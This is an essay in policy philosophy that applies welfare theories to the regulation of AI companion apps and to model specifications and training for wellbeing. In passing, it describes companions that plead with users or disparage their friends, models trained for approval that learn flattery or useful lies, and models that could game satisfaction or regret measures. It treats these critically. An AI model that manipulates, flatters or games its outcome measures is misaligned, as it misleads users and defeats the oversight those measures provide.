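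*Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* (2011) concludes that the objection succeeds against a narrow reading of Sen, on which society or theorists judge what is best for people. Sen also criticises the narrow version, for leaving too little room for liberty. The objection is weaker against a broader reading. That seems right, but a statistical office still has to choose indicators, and any choice favours some people's reasons over others'.

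In *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, Jansson (2016) argues that public reasoning does not free Sen from perfectionism, the idea that some things are good for people whatever they want. Sen's judgement that deliberation is valuable did not itself come from a process of deliberation, and someone who prefers to follow her priest or her horoscope might disagree with it.

Sugden faces a version of the same problem. Fumagalli points out that Sugden wants to stay neutral between conceptions of the good, yet needs to show that having more opportunity is good for everyone. Any standard has to start from some value, so standards are best compared by how much they impose on people. Committing to hear people out imposes far less than ranking how they should spend their evenings.

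### Secure the option and leave its use to the person

Nussbaum has a fixed list of capabilities, so she cannot give Sen's reply. She answers that the state should secure each capability and let people decide whether to use it. Someone with leisure, for example, may choose to work all the time. *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* places her close to Mill, because she lets people act on their desires as long as they do not harm others. In *Policy Without Paternalism*, Begon (2013) presents this as a middle way between two demands on the state, to respect autonomy and to promote well-being. Central capabilities guarantee everyone access to what a flourishing life requires, while leaving room for choice.

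The government would make sure that the app's user could see her friends on Fridays. It could keep the evening bus running and make sure that she could leave the app without losing her records. If she still stayed home with the app, the government would not interfere.

Nussbaum makes an exception for children, who must go to school and receive health care because otherwise they will not have the capabilities as adults. She also allows the state to promote a functioning, within limits, when people's other capabilities depend on it. This can justify some rules on health and safety, or on choices that would permanently destroy a capability. She also does not want governments to make respect optional. She argues that it would be absurd for a state to give each citizen a penny and offer to treat her with dignity if she hands it back, or humiliate her if she keeps it.

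The second exception could cover a great many cases in an economy run by AI. If leaving every decision to an assistant gradually destroys people's ability to decide, an official could say that practical reason underpins all the other capabilities and require everyone to make some decisions unaided. This might be sensible for trainee doctors, but it would be plain paternalism for a retired man who is glad he no longer has to compare gas tariffs. The exception therefore needs evidence that people are losing an ability they could not easily recover, and that other important capabilities depend on it.

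### Lists and the people who reject them

Objective-list theories face the charge most directly, since they can contradict a person about her own good. Arneson, who devised the example of the pill that removes a man's attachments, accepts this but denies that it makes the theory illiberal. Claiming that friendship is good for the app's user doesn't imply that anyone may push her towards it, so a list theorist can believe that she is missing something important and still think the state should stay out of it.

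He accepts some paternalism, though. He thinks that even overriding an informed choice can be right if it prevents a great loss and restricts the person's liberty only slightly. He has also argued that a strict ban on paternalism mainly benefits people who choose well, because the lack of protection harms those who choose badly. This argument is somewhat persuasive for AI products that adapt to each user, since they can identify who is easiest to exploit. But being bad at cancelling subscriptions doesn't make someone incompetent to choose her friends, so any protection should closely match the weakness that justifies it.

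Another reply is to include autonomy on the list of goods, as Rice and Reichlin do. Overriding a person's choice then takes away something that is good for her, so the gain has to be greater than that loss. The philosopher Joseph Raz goes further, arguing that governments may encourage valuable ways of life but should rarely use coercion to do so, because fines and prison reduce people's autonomy in general as well as removing a worthless option.

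How much protection this gives depends on how autonomy enters the theory. Suppose that banning the app would raise its user's welfare by 3 units through renewed friendships, and that overruling her would lower it by 2 units through lost autonomy. The net gain of 1 unit favours a ban. A developer's lawyer could argue that the loss is really 4 units, and nobody has a method for settling the dispute. An official could even claim that the ban increases her autonomy overall, because it frees her from an attachment. To block that argument, the theory has to treat autonomy as a limit on what others may do to her, as well as a part of her welfare.

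Many goods on the lists are also hard to force on people. A government that makes the user meet her friends for coffee cannot make her fond of them, and an achievement imposed on her is hardly hers. Governments can usually remove obstacles to these goods instead. Pleasure and health are easier to produce without a person's cooperation, so they are riskier goals to give an official with strong powers.

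### Binding policy to people's own values

The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius propose a compromise they call pragmatic subjectivism. They leave open what well-being is. Even if an objective list is correct, they argue, a government acts on behalf of its citizens and should promote well-being as those citizens understand it. As Fumagalli notes, this means judging policies by people's values instead of their preferences. Haybron and Tiberius use "values" to mean fairly stable commitments about what matters in one's life. For example, someone can value sleep but prefer to spend another hour on their phone.

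This works well for an ordinary bad habit. If the app's user values her friendships and independence but keeps reaching for her phone, her own values count against the app. A regulator who acted on those values would be correcting how she pursues them, and would have no justification for promoting friendship to a man who, on reflection, values solitude.

It works less well if the app has changed her values too. Suppose that after two years she sincerely believes that human friends are unreliable and that the companion understands her better. Pragmatic subjectivism would then tell the government to help her arrange her life around the companion. The government could discount any value that she would give up on learning how the developer had shaped it. That would work in some cases, but a person who has come to love the companion may learn of the developer's plans and not care. Haybron and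 Tiberius could accept this result, since they aim to limit what governments impose, and a government that may reject sincere values because of their history has great power.

### Choice whatever people come to want

Sugden's opportunity criterion avoids having to decide which values are authentic. He addresses his recommendations to individuals who might agree to a set of rules, and asks what each could accept from her own point of view. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* describes this approach as contractarian and says that its core idea is not a judgement about well-being. In a competitive market, producers supply whatever consumers will pay for, "whether their reasons for wanting it are good, bad or non-existent". Sugden thinks people can value this even if their preferences are unstable.

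Sugden's opportunity criterion counts against a developer who hides the cancel button or refuses to export a user's records, because both take options away from her. Sugden also relies on competition to connect people's real income to their opportunities, and Fumagalli objects that markets are often not competitive. A developer who raises the fee for attached users from £10 to £35 has the kind of market power that weakens this connection.

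Sugden's standard does not protect against manufactured preferences, because he respects a person's later choices as much as her earlier ones. If the app leaves every option open but makes her want one of them far more, she has lost nothing by this standard. The economists Malte Dold and Christian Schubert, whom Fumagalli quotes, describe Sugden's ideal person as "a faceless being that stumbles through life", driven by whatever tastes she picks up.

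The criterion also gives no value to the ability to restrict one's own future choices. Suppose the user asks the developer to lock her out of the app after 11 p.m. and to ignore any later pleas, because she knows she will want to use it at midnight. Sugden regards such cases as exceptional, while Fumagalli replies that people routinely restrict themselves. Products designed to build attachment will probably strengthen Fumagalli's case, because people will have more reason to limit their own use of them.

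*Taking psychology seriously* calls the criterion a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. It draws on self-determination theory, a psychological theory that distinguishes between acting on motives one endorses and acting under pressure. On that view, a person can have a hundred options and still feel pushed into one of them. Adding this distinction would let Sugden object to the app, but he would then have to say who decides whether her wants are really her own, a question he wanted to avoid.

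### Questioning a preference without dismissing the person

Khader handles that question better. When she judges a preference to be adaptive, she does not infer that the person lacks autonomy or can't reason, because people seldom accept deprivation in every part of life. A woman who thinks she deserves less food than her husband may still bargain hard over the price of her vegetables.

Khader treats an apparently harmful preference as a reason to start a conversation. The outsider finds out what the person gains from it, what alternatives she has and what she believes about them, and must be prepared to learn that the preference isn't harmful after all. If it is, the usual response is to work with her to change her conditions rather than overrule her choice.

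The app's user might say that she uses it because the last bus now leaves at eight. Her preference would then be a sensible response to bad transport, and restricting the app would leave her without company or a chatbot. She might say that her friends find her tiresome, which somebody could check by asking them. Or she might say that she works nights, sees her sister every Sunday and likes talking to a chatbot at four in the morning, in which case there may be no problem to fix.

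Khader had in mind development workers who can talk with the people they hope to help. A regulator can't do that with a million users, but it could interview a few hundred before deciding what the low scores mean. It would also need to adapt Khader's approach to wants that have grown, since the bad condition may be the product. Asking users about their options would not reveal how the developer tuned the app, so the regulator would have to get that information from the developer.

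### Deferring to the firm

Anti-paternalists assume that leaving a preference alone leaves the decision to the person who has it. But if a firm's system helped to form the preference, respecting it also means accepting the firm's influence. The developer wanted the app's user to want the app, so a regulator who treats her £40 valuation as final gives the developer much of what it wanted. In that situation, no policy leaves her choices free from other people's influence.

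This is a good reply to the charge that it is paternalistic to restrict how a firm builds attachment. A rule against making the companion plead when users sign off overrules the developer's judgement about what users should want, and few users would say they valued the pleading. The reply is much weaker as a reason to take the app from someone who is already attached, because she will miss the companion no matter who caused her preference.

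It also does not show that the official would choose better. The developer wants revenue, but a minister may want good headlines or quieter citizens. A government that steers people towards its own list of goods and then cites their approval deserves the same suspicion as the developer. Thaler and Sunstein's test would not detect this steering, because people who have been steered successfully will judge themselves better off.

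The greatest danger is that the argument has no clear limit. As Hayek observed, most wants come from other people. Once nearly everyone uses an AI assistant, nearly every opinion will have passed through some firm's system, and an official who disliked how young people voted could say that their views came from a chatbot. Governments have long blamed dissent on foreign propaganda, and blaming it on AI would sound more scientific.

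In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer chatbots increased people's interest in AI companionship only modestly compared with the colder ones. This supports a complaint about designing chatbots to be warm, but it does not justify attributing all of a user's interest in AI companions to a firm, since people who talked to the colder versions were interested too.

The remedy can also be limited. A regulator could have the developer switch off the features that build attachment, then check several months later how much the user would pay for the app. If she would pay only £8, she has corrected the £40 figure herself. If she would still pay £40, the attachment may have outlasted its cause, as addictions often do, or she may just like the app. The regulator could ask her why, but it should let her keep the app unless there is evidence that she is still unable to leave.

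## What each standard would permit in AI governance

The most intrusive way a government could use a welfare standard is to take the app away from its user. Most uses would affect her less directly. A statistical office can use a standard to track how the country is doing, lawmakers can build one into product rules, and developers can train models to follow one. Interference tends to increase in that order, since publishing a statistic restricts nobody, while training a model affects every reply she gets.

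### Monitoring and appraisal

*Governing AI for Collective Wellbeing* (2026), from the independent foundation Carnegie UK, urges policymakers to make collective wellbeing their main test for governing AI across the UK. On the definition in the foundation's *Why wellbeing must drive government decisions*, a society has wellbeing when all its members can meet the needs of a good life, both today and later on. Carnegie UK divides this into four domains: social (support and services), economic (a decent minimum living standard), environmental (living within the planet's resources) and democratic (a voice in decisions that affect us).

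This is closer to an objective list with floors than to a measure of happiness, and it covers both adults and children. The democratic domain includes people's say in decisions, which is missing from the UN's dashboard. The data still come from asking people about their lives, so they share the weaknesses of other self-reports.

Carnegie UK's index of collective wellbeing fell over the year to October 2026. *UK wellbeing falls as living standards decline and discrimination rises* (2026) reports that the social and economic domains declined while the other two did not improve. In *Putting wellbeing at the heart of decision-making part 2*, the foundation has committed to publishing the index until 2030, which should make long-term trends visible.

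But an index like this can't detect the effect of one product. Suppose a companion app lowers the life satisfaction of a million users by 0.05 points in a country of 50 million adults. The national average falls by 0.001 points. In a survey of 5,000 people, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of that average is about 0.028 points, nearly thirty times as large as the fall.

Appraising particular decisions is more promising, and Carnegie UK's report emphasises AI in the public sector, where governments make those decisions themselves. Suppose a council could save £1 million a year by replacing its benefits counter with an AI system. If this lowered the life satisfaction of 800 claimants by 0.2 points for a year, the loss would be 160 WELLBYs, or about £2.1 million, so the council should keep the counter. With fewer than about 385 such claimants, the saving would exceed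 the loss. Carnegie UK's wider standard would also require the council to ask whether claimants had a say and could still get the support they need, whatever the result of this calculation.

Other proposals would have governments steer AI without committing them to a measure of welfare. *Acceleration is not a strategy*, from the think tank IPPR, calls for directing AI towards "public value". The *Policy Brief* from ai@cam, at the University of Cambridge, notes that participants in public dialogues have consistently asked for AI that serves shared health, wellbeing and prosperity. These aims are easy to agree on partly because they don't specify what to do when health and prosperity conflict.

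### Rules for products

IEEE, the engineers' professional association, published standard 7010 in 2020 to help organisations assess how AI systems affect well-being. An organisation first identifies and consults the people its system might affect. It then chooses indicators, collects data before and after release, uses the results to improve the system, and repeats the process. The indicators cover twelve domains, including life satisfaction, feelings, community, health, government and work.

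The IEEE standard therefore combines subjective well-being with an objective list, and it covers anyone a system affects. It is a recommended practice, so firms may ignore it, and it sets no pass mark. The companion app's developer could follow every step, find that its users see their friends less, and decide that the users' better moods made up for it.

Laws on companion chatbots are narrower but binding. The table describes three laws as originally adopted and a draft that China's internet regulator published for comment.

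| Rule | What it requires for adults | Extra protection for minors | Closest welfare standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (in force from January 2026) | disclosure that the companion is AI if a reasonable person could be misled; a protocol on suicide and self-harm | reminders every three hours to take a break; limits on sexual content | informed preferences, with a floor for safety |
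| New York's companion law (in force from November 2025) | reminders at least every three hours that the companion is not human; a protocol on self-harm | none | informed preferences, with a floor for safety |
| The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation (in force from February 2025) | no manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | a ban on harmfully exploiting vulnerability due to age, which also protects older people | informed preferences, but only where harm is serious |
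| China's draft rules (December 2025) | no design that aims to replace social contact or create dependence; a reminder after two hours; an easy way to leave | a guardian's consent for emotional companionship | an objective list that includes social contact |

The American laws are mostly based on the assumption that adults will choose well if they know what they are talking to. An earlier version of SB 243 would have gone further by requiring firms to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines use to keep people playing. Legislators removed that requirement. China's draft comes closest to treating human company as good for people whether or not they want it, but it applies that judgement to firms' design goals and does not limit how long an adult may chat.

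### What developers tell their models to do

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting agency means making people better able to think things through, decide and act on their own. Care means taking account of everyone the model's work affects, following relevant norms and being dependable. Neither value requires a model to make users as happy as possible.

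A user's intent is ambiguous when what she wants now conflicts with what she wants in the long run. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's answer. A model fails its users if it seeks immediate approval, but it also risks paternalism if it privately decides what they "really" want. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant facts or a chance to think. For instance, it can point out that she may regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made.

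This is an informed-preference standard in which the user remains the judge. Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle hard cases. A contented user of an AI companion is a hard case. The red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which Mowshowitz says are unchanged, don't help here because they concern severe harms such as acts of violence.

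OpenAI lets developers direct their own applications within the limits it sets, so the companion app's behavior also depends on its developer. If a developer can switch off the new defaults on human agency, those defaults will do little for the users who need them most. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully follow the updated document.

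Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules. Under it, Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about us is engaging. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping her find support elsewhere. Such reliance is acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. The constitution also warns against moralising. When a legal activity endangers only the person who asks about it, Claude should generally lean towards respecting her autonomy.

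Anthropic's constitution also bars Claude from manipulating users against their interests, for example by exploiting their emotions, even if an app's developer asks it to. This rule comes closer to ruling out a companion that pleads when its user signs off than a general commitment to agency does. But someone must still decide whether a companion's sad goodbye is manipulation or acceptable role-play.

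### Training for well-being

Written principles matter less if training rewards something else. Anderson and colleagues argue that training models on which replies people prefer teaches them to win approval in the next turn, while the effects on someone's life appear weeks later and may go unnoticed. Their proposed well-being mode would let users choose whether the model acts as a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them.

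Researchers would follow up with volunteers days or weeks later to find out whether the mode works. They could use existing questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which measures several dimensions of flourishing, and also ask about regret or progress towards a goal. They could first use the results to evaluate models and later, once the results are validated, to train them.

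Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, in order of cost:

- **Scores for single replies:** a psychologist might reward a reply that helps someone tolerate uncertainty or see another person's side.
- **Predictions:** a second model learns to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, which gives the first model feedback sooner.
- **Comparisons of whole conversations:** training favours the conversations that people regret less afterwards.

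A user might keep asking an AI whether a man who hasn't replied to her is interested. Telling her each time that he is probably busy may be kind and even true. But over several weeks, these answers can delay a realisation that would have done her good, and scoring each answer separately would not show this.

They answer four objections. Some say preference training is the best default, and they reply that they want to add an option, not replace the default. They accept that measuring long-term outcomes is difficult and could invade people's privacy, so they want voluntary follow-ups that collect little data. They think changing the product alone would not be enough, because a model trained for approval would keep working against the changes. They respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode, get brief reasons when the model disagrees and can overrule it. They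 admit that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want those audited too.

This is about as unpaternalistic as a well-being mode could be, but the same safeguards limit what it can achieve. Someone who already thinks she is too dependent may choose the coach. But the app's user wanted a friend who agrees with her, and flattery was the most popular choice in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

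Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would protect everyone, including people who never change a setting. They oppose training models on aggregated preferences at all, because what people reward in the moment often conflicts with what they say they value. They would instead train models for competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Models that meet these requirements could adapt to different cultures and values.

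Competence depends on results, so developers should judge a business plan by whether it produces a working business, not by whether the user liked it. But a model trained only on results would learn to tell useful lies. Exaggerating how well a treatment works, for example, can make patients more likely to take it. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a constraint, so that no benefit to the user can justify deceiving her. An AI companion could not falsely tell a user that her friends are desperate to see her, even if the lie would get her out of the house.

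Critics might call the floor commercially unrealistic, undemocratic or Western. Kazeev and Phan reply that AI companies already treat flattery as a defect, even though their training methods produce it. They value democratic procedures, but point out that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that "aggregated preferences" are in practice those of whichever people the companies paid to rate answers. They concede that their defence of the floor comes from a particular tradition. But they argue that the floor is distinctive because accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against outcomes, while views on gender roles have no such external test.

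Kazeev and Phan claim that an outcome, unlike a human rater, cannot be flattered. That is true of a firm's bank balance, but less so of welfare. If the outcome is life satisfaction, the user is still the rater, just at a later date. A model trained to raise her score next month could learn to lower her expectations, and one trained to reduce regret could learn to persuade her not to regret anything. Anderson and colleagues' proposal has the same weakness. Developers should therefore keep some outcomes, such as how often people see their friends or whether they can manage without the model, out of training and use them only as checks.

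### A companion that one adult wants to keep

Suppose the app's user is a competent adult who has had her companion for a year and wants to keep it. She pays £10 a month and would pay £40. Her evenings are more pleasant, and the unpleasant share of her waking time has fallen from 12.5% to 10%. But her life satisfaction has dropped from 7 to 6.8, and she sees friends on two evenings a month instead of eight. A randomised trial has found the same changes in users like her, so we can attribute them to the app.

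| Standard | Verdict | Response it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | a gain of £360 a year | none |
| Informed preferences | depends on what she wants after seeing the trial's results | information, or a model that raises the subject |
| Experienced utility | a gain | none, or even a subsidy |
| Life satisfaction | a loss of 0.2 WELLBYs, or £2,600 a year | whichever response raises satisfaction most, possibly a limit |
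| Capability | depends on whether she could still see her friends and leave the app | a default she can change, and a duty on the firm to make leaving easy |
| Objective list | probably a loss, since she has less friendship but more pleasure | a design duty, or a limit if autonomy has little weight |
| Floors on isolation and manipulation | a breach if two evenings is below the minimum or the firm manipulated her | a design duty, whatever the average effect |

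A regulator could settle some of these disagreements by finding out whether her friends still invite her and whether she can cancel. But she and the regulator could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether pleasant evenings make up for lost friendships.

Telling her the trial's results has the widest support, because even someone who thinks the app is good for her has little reason to hide them. She may read them, feel briefly uneasy and go back to chatting. If she understood them, an informed-preference standard gives no grounds for intervening further.

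A default that silences the companion at 11 p.m. unless she changes the setting could help. The regulator would also need a rule about how the app may ask her to change it. If the companion tells her every night that it hates having to leave, she will soon change the setting.

Having the model itself refuse is a less precise approach. A model that refuses to be anyone's companion replaces the user's goals with its developer's, which both OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to avoid. It could instead keep talking to a user but refuse to plead with her or disparage her friends, so that she loses only the behaviour that works against her.

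Existing law would barely affect her. An adult who isn't suicidal and knows that her companion is AI would notice almost no effect from SB 243. The EU's ban would apply only if the developer had manipulated her and the harm was significant, and it is unclear whether six lost evenings a month would count as significant. China's draft would apply to the companion's design if a regulator could show that the developer meant it to replace her friends.

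### Why a duty on the firm can leave her freer

A limit on use restricts the user directly, while a design duty restricts the developer. Suppose the user now chats for 90 minutes every evening, or 630 minutes a week. Without the unprompted messages and the pleading, she would chat for 20 minutes on six evenings and 150 minutes on the one evening when she feels low, or 270 minutes a week.

A limit of an hour a day would reduce her use to 420 minutes a week. The developer's techniques would still keep her on the app for the full hour on evenings when she would rather have done something else, and the limit would cut her off after an hour on the one evening when she most wanted company. A ban on the techniques would reduce her use by more, to 270 minutes, without ending any conversation she wanted to continue.

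She may like it when the companion messages first, and a duty that banned this outright would take that away. The regulator could let her request such messages, as long as the companion never suggests requesting them. The duty may also come too late for someone who is already attached and might keep chatting for 90 minutes out of habit.

A rule against pleading is also harder to enforce. An inspector can check a timer in a minute, but "pleading" needs a definition, and a model trained to increase use may learn subtler tactics, such as starting a good story just before bedtime. A better rule would target the effect. The regulator could require the developer to compare versions of the app and show that users who say goodbye can leave about as quickly as they do with a plain chatbot.

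Limits are still useful for people who request them, and requiring the firm to honour their requests would give these people more control over their lives. A compulsory limit for every adult is much harder to defend, because it would need evidence of serious harm that design duties had failed to prevent. An effect of 0.2 points on life satisfaction is not enough.

### Who chooses the standard

In practice, companies make many of these decisions first. OpenAI writes its Model Spec and trains models to respect its limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within both. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it hopes more people will be able to "access, understand, and help shape" AI. Publishing the rules helps people understand them and quote them back to the company, but the company decides whether to change them.

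Riso (2026), in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*, argues that society cannot leave the steering of AI to technology companies or markets alone. Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing each version of their floor with the reasons for it, and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. That is a good start, but challenges will achieve little if nobody has to answer them. Users who think a model has wrongly treated them as dependent should be able to see the reason and turn the behaviour off. Groups with evidence of harm, including people whose friends have stopped contacting them, should be able to demand a test and a public reply. Legislatures should be able to overrule the result, because voters can remove legislators.

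Scale makes this more urgent. If an update makes an AI companion with a billion users slightly warmer, and one user in a hundred sees friends on one fewer evening a month as a result, that is 10 million lost evenings a month. The average effect is only 0.01 evenings per user per month, so if monthly evenings with friends have a standard deviation of 4, a trial would need about 2.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The developer could run that trial in a week or two of ordinary product testing, but almost nobody else could run it.

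A regulator needs access to the developer's experiments as well as its published principles. Anderson and colleagues want developers to disclose what each mode optimises for and to repeat the same well-being tests after every major update. An outside body should choose some of those tests, so that the developer isn't judged only by tests it picked itself.

A few companies could also make the same contested choice for everyone. If every major model urged people to see their friends, a contented loner would have no chatbot that left him alone. If they all told people that human company was overrated, the damage could be much worse and harder to notice, because people would have no different model for comparison. Common rules make sense for deception, manipulation and the freedom to leave. But companies should differ on how strongly a companion encourages its user to go out, and users should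 be able to change that setting.
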